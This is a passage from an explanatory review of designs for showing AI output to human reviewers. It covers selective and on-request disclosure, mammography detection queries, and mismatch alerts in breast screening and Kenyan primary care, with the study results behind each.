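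*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that needs no earlier data about a person. It tries different kinds of help, records whether the person's answers are right, and gradually favors the help that has worked for that person on similar cases. One version finds the most similar earlier cases and compares the person's error rates under each kind of help, while occasionally trying kinds it has used less.

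The researchers tested the system with 80 people. On an image task, it could show a person nothing, a model's prediction, or the consensus of human experts. The researchers had distorted the images so that different kinds of help worked for different animals, and the system clearly did better than always making any one of these choices. On questions about four school and university subjects, it did no better than always showing a language model's answer, because most people benefited from that answer in nearly every subject. It did learn to hide the answer from some people who were good at mathematics, the model's weak subject.

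The system needs feedback on whether each answer was right before it chooses help for the next case. An organisation that had the right answers immediately would seldom need a reviewer. An organisation without them could mix in test cases with known answers, but the system would then learn a reviewer's strengths slowly, and possibly only on the kinds of cases that are easy to check.

### Selective help changes how people use it

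These experiments suggest that a reviewer's answer depends on how often the AI has helped before. In Noti and Chen's study, when advice was given on randomly chosen cases, people who happened to get it less often followed it more. People adopted the algorithm's exact estimate 73.5% of the time under the learned policy, but 30.5% of the time when they got advice on every case. The policies also gave advice on different cases, so how rarely advice came may not explain the whole gap.

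Ma and colleagues found signs of the opposite. People who often couldn't see the AI's recommendation seemed to become sceptical of it and sometimes didn't use it when it was shown and correct. Perhaps people value rare advice if they think the AI gives it only when it has something to add, but lose interest if they get used to working alone. Wolczynski and colleagues also found that the effect of an AI's earlier silence depended on how expert people felt.

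Records from people who always or never saw AI output may give the wrong estimates for people who see it only sometimes. A designer could deal with this by running the policy, randomly reversing its choice on a small share of cases, and updating the estimates from the results.

### Withholding combined with automation

If an organisation lets the AI alone decide the cases where the AI is most confident, it still has to choose what to show people on the rest. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) studied this choice in a fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. They measured V(x), the share of statements people judge correctly when the AI assigns probability x to the statement being true. If the AI's probabilities are well calibrated, the AI deciding alone is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger.

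When the AI was confident, people who saw its probability were less accurate than the AI alone, mainly because they put too much weight on their own information. It was therefore better to let the AI judge those statements alone. For the other statements, full disclosure was the best policy because V was convex, meaning that its graph curves upward. Suppose the AI gives half the statements a probability of 50% and the other half 90%. Reporting 70% for all of them gives an accuracy of V(70%), while disclosing the exact probabilities gives the average of V(50%) and V(90%), which is at least as high when V is convex.

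The researchers tested five policies in a second experiment. Automation with full disclosure had the highest accuracy, but its lead over automation with no disclosure was small and not statistically significant. (Without automation, full disclosure was clearly better than none.) Jain and colleagues also found that, once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about, practised raters were about as accurate with the AI's evidence as without it.

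If disclosure adds so little on the uncertain cases, an organisation that wants independent judgments can hide the output there and lose hardly any accuracy. Nobody would be checking the AI's confident mistakes, though, and the result may not hold for other tasks.

Agarwal and colleagues assume that V stays the same when the disclosure policy changes. Their second experiment supports this assumption, since the forecasts for all five policies were within 1.6 points of the results. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, argue that this kind of approach is less reliable when the reviewer and the AI draw on the same information. For example, a doctor may count a test result twice, once directly and once through an AI recommendation that already reflects it.

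In their mathematical model, people always make this mistake. If the AI and the reviewer share little information, the reviewer still benefits from seeing the AI's output. With moderate overlap, a weak AI's output makes the reviewer less accurate, so withholding it is best until the AI improves. With high overlap, the best option is always either the reviewer alone or the AI alone. In every case, a good enough AI is most accurate by itself, unless people get better at using it.

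Agarwal and colleagues' estimates support the same conclusion. When they replaced GPT-4o, the model in their experiment, with GPT-5.6 Sol, the best policy sent a much smaller but still substantial share of statements to people, and its estimated accuracy was only negligibly higher than with full automation. If average accuracy is the only aim, there may soon be little reason to involve a reviewer in this task.

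### When accuracy rewards agreement

The value-of-information rule counts each error equally, whether or not the AI made it too. Let p be the AI's error rate on a kind of case. The value can then be split into two parts:

value of information = (1 − p) · (fall in reviewer errors where the AI is right) − p · (rise in reviewer errors where the AI is wrong)

For a good AI, p is small, so the rule gives little weight to mistakes the reviewer stops catching. Suppose the example above has 300 medium cases, and the AI is wrong on 36 of them.

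| Reviewer's errors | Without AI output | With AI output |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (264 cases) | 72 | 15 |
| AI wrong (36 cases) | 18 | 30 |
| All 300 cases | 90 | 45 |

Seeing the output halves the reviewer's errors, so the rule strongly favors showing it. But the reviewer then catches only 6 of the AI's 36 mistakes, down from 18. So although the policy lowers the team's error rate to 17.5%, it removes two thirds of the reviewer's corrections in the cases where it discloses the output.

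A designer can change what the rule optimises by counting an uncaught AI mistake as w times as bad as any other error. In this example, showing the output prevents 57 ordinary errors but adds 12 uncaught AI mistakes, so the rule withholds it if w is 5 or more. This version needs reliable estimates of how reviewers do when the AI is wrong, which are hard to get because there are few such cases to learn from. In the live photograph experiment, for instance, the prediction set left out the right answer in only 86 of the 1,827 judgments analysed.

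The problem is easy to miss if the AI in a test makes no mistakes. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, simulated a user whose attention to an AI falls after redundant advice and rises after useful advice. Withholding advice on familiar tasks led to 91% correct decisions, compared with 85% for constant advice and 77% for none. The simulated AI was always right, so keeping the user willing to follow its advice could only improve decisions. With a fallible AI, the same willingness would also lead the user to adopt more of its mistakes.

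Accuracy can also hide a change in the kind of errors people make. Under Noti and Chen's policy, people rated a much smaller share of compliant defendants high-risk, but they rated 51% of violators low-risk, compared with 36% without advice. Whether that is an improvement depends on how a court weighs needless detention against new offences.

Still, selective advice may protect some independence as a side effect. When people always saw the algorithm's estimates, even the estimates they made before seeing its advice came to resemble it. The algorithm never gave a risk of zero, and they almost stopped doing so too. People without advice gave a risk of zero 10.5% of the time, and were more accurate than usual when they did. People advised under the learned policy did so 11.0% of the time, and these estimates remained accurate. This shows that they kept using a kind of judgment the algorithm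 lacked, although Noti and Chen did not measure how often people and the algorithm erred on the same defendants.

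## Disclosing only when the reviewer asks

A designer can let the reviewer ask for the AI's output instead of having software predict when it will help. When reviewers don't ask, they judge the case without the AI's influence. But people tend to ask when they are unsure, which is when they are easiest to sway, and they get no help when they are confident but wrong. In one experiment, designs that delayed the AI's verdict or hid it behind a button removed about half of the harm from its mistakes. In other experiments, people asked for advice so often that making it optional hardly mattered.

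### What the reviewer can ask for

Suppose a radiologist reads scans with the help of software. Three designs give the radiologist some control over what to see.

| Design | Visible from the start | Revealed on request |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation on request | Scan and verdict | Reasons for the verdict |
| Verdict on request | Scan only | Verdict on the whole scan |
| Query | Scan only | Software's assessment of one spot or diagnosis the radiologist has picked |

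If only the explanation is hidden, the radiologist sees the verdict from the start, and it can influence their first judgment. The other two designs, which reveal the verdict at the press of a button or respond to queries, let the radiologist form a judgment first. A radiologist can skip that step by pressing the button immediately, but making a query requires at least finding something to ask about. Miller's evaluative AI uses queries about hypotheses.

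### Do people open explanations?

An explanation shown only on request can help only the people who open it. *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019) describes 24 people using a tutoring system that could explain its hints. On average, they opened an explanation for three quarters of the hints they received. They spent an average of 38.5 seconds per hint on explanations, but this ranged from under a second to 140 seconds.

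People using a tutor presumably want to learn, so this rate may be higher than in ordinary review work. In the earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, few people clicked on an AI's sources. Participants in Kornowicz's experiment had to press a button to see evidence, and they made little use of it.

People may also open an explanation without reading it closely. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that participants often did not read explanations in detail. It adds, from its authors' own experience with language models, that people often notice a source is present but pay less attention to its content. If reviewers do the same, a link could make a verdict more convincing even when they don't follow it.

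### A button that reveals the verdict

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested a button that revealed an AI's suggestion and explanation. They suspected that people seldom evaluate each explanation and instead form a general view of the AI's competence. They borrowed the idea of a cognitive forcing function from medicine, where tools such as checklists and a pause before a diagnosis interrupt quick, intuitive decisions. They also cited evidence that people may resist unsolicited advice that contradicts their first idea.

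The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then picked a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the other cases, it failed to recognise that ingredient and suggested removing a different one.

Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of them added a confidence score when the AI was unsure. Three forcing designs delayed the suggestion and explanation until people pressed the button, gave their own answer, or waited 30 seconds, depending on the design. The table shows how well people found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong.

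| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's mistake | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made a different mistake | – | 27% | 26% |

People using the ordinary designs were 41 points less accurate than people who had no AI, while those using the forcing designs were 22 points less accurate. Delaying the AI's output therefore removed about half of that loss.

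These figures average over each type of design, so they don't measure how well the button worked on its own. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, but each participant used only two designs and saw three AI mistakes with each, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

People answered 56% of all questions correctly with the ordinary designs and 57% with the forcing designs, compared with 42% without AI. The forcing designs must therefore have made people less accurate when the AI was right. The published averages imply that accuracy in those cases fell from roughly 72% to 67%.

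Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They also trusted and liked them slightly less, though not significantly overall. People high in need for cognition, the liking for demanding thought described earlier, did trust and like them significantly less. Yet these people also benefited more, as the share who followed the AI's mistakes fell from 77% to 57%. Among the others, the fall from 50% to 37% was not significant. An organisation that chose the design its reviewers preferred might therefore pick one that leads them to miss more errors.

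The button may work partly by keeping people from seeing the AI's mistakes, without making them think harder. In the later study of exercise advice by Buçinca and colleagues, even people high in need for cognition pressed a similar button only 52% of the time, and people low in it seldom pressed it.

### Querying one spot on a mammogram

Radiologists tested showing computer output only on request well before today's AI models. Older software for computer-aided detection automatically marked suspicious areas on a mammogram, and radiologists complained that too many of the marks were false alarms. In *An interactive computer aided decision support system for detection of masses*, Karssemeijer, Hupse and colleagues describe a workstation that hid the marks until the radiologist queried a region. They wanted to help radiologists judge areas they had already noticed rather than alert them to ones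 they had missed.

In *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* (Samulski, Hupse and colleagues, 2010), four screening radiologists and five non-radiologists read 120 cases. In 40 of these, the original screening had missed a cancer. At false-alarm rates below 10%, readers found an average of 25.1% of the cancers without the software and 34.8% when they could query it. Reading time was almost unchanged, at about 85 seconds per case.

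*Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography* (Hupse, Samulski and colleagues, 2013) is the main study comparing automatic prompts with queries, where readers ask for the software's output. Nine screening radiologists and three residents read 200 cases twice, once with each method. The researchers scored how well readers found and located cancers at low false-alarm rates. The average score rose significantly from 0.57 without the software to 0.62 with queries, but prompts made no difference. AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts* reports that readers found 73 of the 80 cancers with queries and 67 with prompts.

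Disclosing only on request may not explain the whole advantage over prompts. According to AuntMinnieEurope, a query gave readers a score for how suspicious a region was, while a prompt only outlined the region. Readers with queries also saw fewer false alarms, because most of them queried only a few regions.

A query can't help with a cancer the reader never notices, even if the software has found it. And if the reader queries a cancer the software has missed, the blank result could persuade the reader to dismiss a correct suspicion. The published averages don't show how often this happened.

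### When cancers are rarer

In the study by Hupse and colleagues, 40% of the cases had cancer, far more than in real screening. People miss more targets when targets are rare, so Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, ran a test in which only 10% of images contained cancer. Twenty people from a university's volunteer pool, none with experience of reading mammograms, judged 1,000 images with automatic marks and 1,000 with marks on request. When marks were on request, participants answered first, then chose whether to check the software's mark and could change their answer.

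| | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic marks | 26% | 30% |
| Marks on request | 32% | 17% |

People asked for the marks on only 34% of images, and about as often whether or not there was a cancer. Most of the extra misses were cancers that the software had marked correctly. Miss rates did not differ significantly when the software had marked the wrong place or nothing. Making the marks optional therefore protected people from false alarms but didn't measurably help them find cancers the software had missed.

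In a second experiment, the marks always appeared after the first answer. People missed 21% of cancers, compared with 29% when the marks were there from the start, and false alarms did not differ significantly. When the software had marked the wrong place, people found more cancers if they had searched the image first. Kunar concludes that readers should always see the marks after a first reading, instead of choosing whether to see them.

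The case against optional marks is weaker than these figures suggest. Many answers in the first experiment took less than a fifth of a second, too fast for a real search, and Kunar discarded about 14% of the data. In the second experiment, she encouraged people to take their time and discarded only 1%. More careful searching could explain part of the difference between 32% and 21%. Trained radiologists might also ask for the marks at different moments than these participants did.

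### Why requests come when people are easiest to sway

If reviewers ask mainly when they are unsure, the cases on which they see the AI's output aren't a random sample. Suppose a reviewer answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and feels sure about 700 of them. Working alone, the reviewer is wrong on 70 of the sure cases and 120 of the 300 unsure ones. The AI is wrong on 40 of the sure cases and 60 of the unsure ones, and within each group its errors are unrelated to the reviewer's.

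Suppose that when a reviewer and the AI disagree, the reviewer adopts the AI's answer two thirds of the time if unsure but only one third of the time if sure. In the puzzle experiment described earlier, the gap between the most and least confident answers was even larger. The reviewer asks for the AI's verdict in every case where they are unsure and in no others.

| AI's verdict | Reviewer's errors | AI's errors caught |
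|---|---|---|
| Never shown | 190 | 72 of 100 |
| Shown on request | 150 | 48 of 100 |
| Always shown | 140 | 36 of 100 |

Showing the verdict on request gives results between the other two. On cases where the reviewer is sure, they still catch 36 of the AI's 40 errors, as they would alone. On cases where they are unsure, they catch only 12 of 60, down from 36 alone. The reviewer also makes 70 errors on the sure cases. The AI has the right answer on 66 of those, but the reviewer doesn't look at it because they see no reason to ask.

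The selection effect makes it hard to tell whether requesting advice makes people more likely to follow it. For example, people in the email experiment by Giacchetta and colleagues followed advice more often when they had requested it (96% against 85%), but the selection effect could explain the difference.

Kunar found that people who asked about a healthy image and saw a false mark raised more false alarms than people who saw such marks automatically. This comparison has the same problem, because the people who asked had chosen which images to check and probably chose ones they already found suspicious. To isolate the effect of asking, researchers could grant only a random half of the requests and show advice on a random sample of cases where nobody asked.

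### Feeling unsure is not the same as being wrong

Disclosing AI outputs only on request works best if reviewers ask about the cases they would otherwise get wrong, but a chatbot experiment suggests that people may not. *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) studied how people use AI on reasoning puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven puzzles alone, and 238 could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on the others.

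| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People consulted it | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Followed it after asking | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Final answers right | 71.0% | 31.5% |

People without the chatbot were right 45.8% of the time, so access to a wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by about 14 points. This average includes the many puzzles on which people didn't ask the chatbot, so the harm must have been greater when they did.

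The figures also give an estimate of how well people chose when to ask. When the chatbot was right, people were 71% accurate, and about 50 of those 71 percentage points came from asking the chatbot and following its answer. The other 21 points came from the 46% of puzzles on which people didn't ask, so they solved about 45% of those, almost the same as people who had no chatbot. If people had asked mainly about puzzles they couldn't solve, they should have done clearly better on the rest.

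This is a rough estimate from averages, and some people may have chosen well while others asked about everything or nothing. The puzzles are also designed to make people feel sure of a wrong answer. But reviewers will face some cases like that, and a request rule gives the least protection in those cases.

Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call uncritical acceptance of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender".

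### When people nearly always ask

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people six hard questions about film details, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. They chose questions that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. Stronger models answered most of them correctly, so the results show how people respond to bad advice, not how often AI gives it.

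In one experiment with 843 people, those with access to the AI had to request its advice. In the next, with 853 new people, the advice appeared automatically. Some people in each experiment gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one.

| | No AI | On request | No AI | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 35% | 1% |
| Declined to answer, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 39% | 7% |
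| Answered correctly, no money at stake | 28% | 11% | 27% | 7% |
| Answered correctly, money at stake | 27% | 16% | 27% | 14% |

The first two columns come from the first experiment and the last two from the second. Advice on request was nearly as harmful as automatic advice. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the two experiments, but the two groups without AI gave similar results, which makes the comparison more credible.

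This is probably because people requested advice on an average of 5.3 of the six questions when no money was at stake and 4.5 when it was, far more often than Kunar's participants asked for marks on mammograms. People have little basis for answering hard trivia questions, while someone who has just searched an image already has an answer. Designers therefore can't assume that making people press a button to see the AI's verdict will limit how often they see it, and should measure the request rate on the actual task.

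The advice also gave people false confidence. In another experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues, average confidence without money at stake was 30 out of 100 for people with no AI and 76 for people who could request its advice. Some review processes rely on people to say when they are unsure, for example by passing hard cases to a senior colleague. If reviewers can ask an AI first, they may stop passing on cases that still need a second look. Recording their answer and confidence before they can ask would show which cases they were unsure about.

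## Disclosing only when the AI disagrees with the reviewer

A reviewer who is confident but wrong has no reason to ask for the AI's output. A mismatch alert can still help, because it appears whenever the reviewer's answer differs from the AI's. In breast screening, these alerts have led radiologists to cancers they had missed at first, with between 11 and about 120 alerts for each cancer found. But reviewers reject many alerts, and no alert appears when the reviewer and the AI make the same mistake. The little evidence available mostly suggests that people don't grow careless when they expect an alert.

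### Judge first, compare afterwards

The reviewer judges the case and records an answer, which software then compares with the AI's verdict. If the two differ, the reviewer sees an alert, often with the AI's evidence, and can keep or change the answer. Otherwise, the reviewer sees nothing.

As with other designs that show the AI's output late, only the reviewer's first answer can be independent, and only if the reviewer gives it before seeing any AI output. A reviewer who is then shown nothing can still infer that the AI agrees, so an organisation that wants a record of independent judgment should save both the first answer and the final one.

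Many systems alert the reviewer to only one kind of disagreement. For example, a clinic may alert radiologists when they clear a scan that the AI rated suspicious, but not when they flag a scan that the AI rated normal. The AI's output then can't lead a radiologist to dismiss a cancer that the AI missed.

### The value of an alert depends on acceptance

Suppose 1,000 patients have cancer. A reviewer working alone misses 200 of them, and the AI independently misses 10%. It therefore detects 180 of the reviewer's 200 misses, and an alert appears for each. If the reviewer accepts half of those alerts, 90 cancers are caught and 110 are still missed. In general:

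final miss rate = m · (1 − d · a)

Here m is the reviewer's own miss rate, d is the share of those misses that the AI detects, and a is the share of correct alerts that the reviewer accepts. In the example, 0.20 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.11, so the miss rate falls from 20% to 11%. It would fall to 2% if the reviewer accepted every correct alert.

Disclosing only disagreements helps less when the AI and the reviewer miss the same cases. If the reviewer's miss rate were 20% and the AI detected only half of those misses, the final miss rate would be 15% if the reviewer accepted half of the alerts and 10% if the reviewer accepted all of them.

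The example also shows why a clinic might choose one-way alerts. The AI misses 100 cancers, and the reviewer catches 80 of those. With two-way alerts, the reviewer would see that the AI disagreed in all 80 cases. If the reviewer deferred to the AI in a quarter of them, total misses would rise from 110 to 130.

The downside is false alerts about healthy patients. Suppose the 1,000 cancers are among 100,000 people, and the reviewer correctly clears 95,000 of the others. If the AI wrongly flags 2% of those, the reviewer gets 1,900 false alerts along with the 180 correct ones. Accepting just 5% of the false alerts would send 95 healthy people for needless tests, about one for each extra cancer found. With more than ten false alerts for every correct one, a reviewer might understandably reject some of the correct ones too.

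### The safety net in German breast screening

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists read each woman's scans separately. If either finds something suspicious, a group of radiologists discusses the case and decides whether to recall her for more tests.

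The AI software included an alert called the safety net, which appeared only when a radiologist called a scan normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious. The alert marked the suspicious region and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

Radiologists decided for each scan whether to use the AI software. The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist had used it. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in this group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group, which was not a significant difference.

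In the AI group, 3,959 scans were suspicious enough to trigger the safety net. Radiologists saw an alert on only 2,233 of these, presumably because they had already flagged most of the others themselves. They accepted 1,077 of the alerts (48%), which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may be too strong, since the alert appeared when one radiologist cleared a scan, and the other radiologist might have flagged it. Some of the cancers may also never have become dangerous, as 61 had not yet invaded the surrounding tissue. The researchers plan to follow the women for two to three years to find out how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct.

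### A "normal" tag before the first reading

Besides the safety net, the software had a feature that tagged scans the AI considered clearly normal, which made up 59% of those in the AI group. Radiologists could see the tag in their worklist before they opened a scan, and could choose to go through only the tagged scans, one after another. Their first judgments were therefore not independent of the AI.

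The tag also complicated the comparison between the groups. Some radiologists read the tagged scans with the AI software and then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues changed their analysis to adjust for the tag and for which radiologists read each scan. The results held up in several checks, but they are weaker evidence than a randomised trial would give.

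Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged scans and 30 seconds on scans with neither a tag nor an alert. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may reduce needless recalls through automation bias. If so, the same bias could also make radiologists miss cancers. The published counts allow a rough check of this, because the AI also assessed the control group's scans.

| Scans the AI considered normal | AI group | Control group |
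|---|---|---|
| Number of scans | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

At the control group's rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36 cancers among these scans instead of 20. The difference could be due to chance or to how radiologists chose their software. They also recalled slightly more of these women, which doesn't suggest that they were clearing the scans without checking them properly. Even if the whole difference is real, 16 missed cancers are few compared with the 204 diagnosed after alerts. But the AI had confidently classified these scans as normal, so only a person could have caught the cancers in them.

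Vara, the software's maker, states on its page *Autonomous AI for European Breast Screening* that its AI is now used in more than half of Germany's national screening. The page advertises the tag and the safety net as one workflow, but a clinic that wanted independent first readings would need the safety net without the tag.

### Alerts after a blind reading

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes GEMINI, a British study of 10,889 women in the Aberdeen area. Two readers and, where necessary, an arbitration panel made the routine decision without seeing any AI output. If they decided against recall but the AI recommended it, the case went to a further arbitration with the AI's marks visible.

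*Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) had earlier tested a similar system in Hungary, where an additional radiologist reviewed the alerts. The table compares its results in live use with those of the other two studies.

| | PRAIM | GEMINI | Hungary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women screened with AI | 260,739 | 10,889 | 15,953 |
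| Alerts reviewed | 2,233 | 1,345 | 1,186 |
| Women recalled after an alert | 541 | 55 | 48 |
| Cancers found after an alert | 204 | 11 | 11 |
| Alerts per cancer | 11 | 122 | 108 |

PRAIM needed far fewer alerts per cancer found, partly because it set a much stricter threshold. Alerts appeared for 0.9% of women in PRAIM, compared with 12.4% in GEMINI and 7.4% in Hungary. PRAIM's alerts also came after a single radiologist had cleared the scan. In the other two studies, alerts came after the routine double reading, so the remaining cancers were probably harder to find.

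A stricter threshold can remove many false alarms while missing few additional cancers. Ng and colleagues calculated that a stricter threshold would have reduced the Hungarian alerts from 1,186 to 457 and missed only one of the 11 cancers.

In GEMINI, 63% of the alert reviews took 30 seconds or less. Reviewers most often dismissed an alert because the area looked the same as on the woman's earlier scans. Four of the 11 cancers had already gone to arbitration once without a recall, so an alert can change the outcome even after people have discussed the case. As in PRAIM, the researchers don't yet know how many of the dismissed alerts were correct.

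Pathologists have used mismatch alerts too. *Validation and real-world clinical application of an artificial intelligence algorithm* (Sandbank, Bataillon and colleagues, 2022) describes a system at an Israeli laboratory that checked 5,954 breast biopsies after a pathologist had diagnosed them. It raised an alert only if the AI's finding was more serious than the pathologist's. Three quarters of the alerts required no change to the diagnosis, and the rest led pathologists to order more tissue sections or stains. In one case, the diagnosis changed from cancer confined to the milk ducts, with a suspicion of very early spread, to invasive cancer.

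### Alerts about a clinician's written decisions

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, uses a language model tool called AI Consult to check clinicians' decisions during patient visits. Clinicians had to request feedback from the first version, and did so in only about 60% of visits. The second version runs whenever a clinician finishes a section of the patient's record. It shows a green tick if the model finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, or a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

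The model reads the clinician's notes before it evaluates the decision, whereas the screening AI scores the scan itself. If the clinician overlooks a symptom and leaves it out of the notes, the model will probably miss it too. The model's errors are therefore less independent of the clinician's than the screening AI's are, even though the clinician decides first.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the AI tool across 39,849 visits. Doctors rated a sample of the visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool, and found that those with it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

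Clinicians often ignored the alerts at first. In both groups, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, counting the alerts that the software recorded but didn't show to clinicians without the tool. Penda then made the tool faster, coached its clinicians and showed them how they ranked against their colleagues on this measure. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. The ranking may have been a risky incentive, because it rewarded clinicians for resolving red alerts whether or not the AI was right.

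A later randomised trial of the tool, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, was less encouraging. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After adjustment, the estimate favoured the tool but was not statistically significant. Experts judged about 92% of 1,000 red alerts to be safe and appropriate, yet clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of them and partly followed another 57.3%. Low acceptance may have limited the benefit, but treatment failure was also so rare that the trial could have missed a modest effect.

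### Does an expected alert make reviewers careless?

People sometimes put less effort into a task when they share it with others, which psychologists call social loafing. A reviewer who expects an alert might likewise search less carefully.

Cymek (2024) tested this with pairs of people in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*. Participants searched simulated mammograms for a rare letter E. Those who believed a second person would check the same images found an average of 4.5 of the 9 targets in each block of images, and people working alone found 3.6. The difference was not significant, and the two groups searched for about the same time. In a second experiment, people who checked images after someone else and could see that person's marks searched for less time than those who went first.

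*Lean back or lean in* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) found that people inspecting circuit boards caught fewer of the defects a robot had missed when they could see the robot's marks. Of the five defects it missed, people working alone found 4.2 on average and those who saw its marks found 3.3, even though both groups inspected nearly the whole surface of the boards. Those who saw the marks may have looked at the same areas with less attention, so a reviewer's search time can't show whether they are still careful.

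Both experiments suggest that it is better for the reviewer to go first, as with a mismatch alert. But Cymek's groups had only about 20 people each, and the session lasted about an hour. Nobody corrected the first inspectors' mistakes, whereas a radiologist who works with alerts for months will repeatedly see them catch errors and may come to depend on the alerts.

The Nairobi clinics provide longer-term evidence. Among clinicians with AI Consult, the share of visits in which the tool's first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% over 11 weeks. It stayed between 45% and 50% among clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. The rate should have risen if the tool had made clinicians careless.

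But a red alert marks a disagreement with the AI, so the fall also means that clinicians' first decisions had moved closer to the AI's. Noti and Chen similarly found that people's own first estimates came to resemble those of an algorithm that always advised them. Reviewers can learn from alerts on earlier cases to judge as the AI does, even if they see no AI output on the current case. This helps when the AI is right, as the independent doctors' ratings suggest it often was, but it may also spread the AI's mistakes.

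In the cancer example, the reviewer's own miss rate would have to rise from 20% to more than 36% before the alerts increased the total number of misses. But carelessness does harm well before that point, because no alert appears for the 100 cancers the AI misses. If the reviewer's own miss rate rose to 30%, the total miss rate would still be only 16.5%, but the reviewer would miss 30 of those 100 cancers instead of 20.

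An organisation could watch for this by mixing in test cases that it knows the AI gets wrong. Airport security similarly inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners attentive. If reviewers began to miss more of these cases after the alerts were introduced, the organisation would know they were relying on the alerts, even if overall accuracy had improved.
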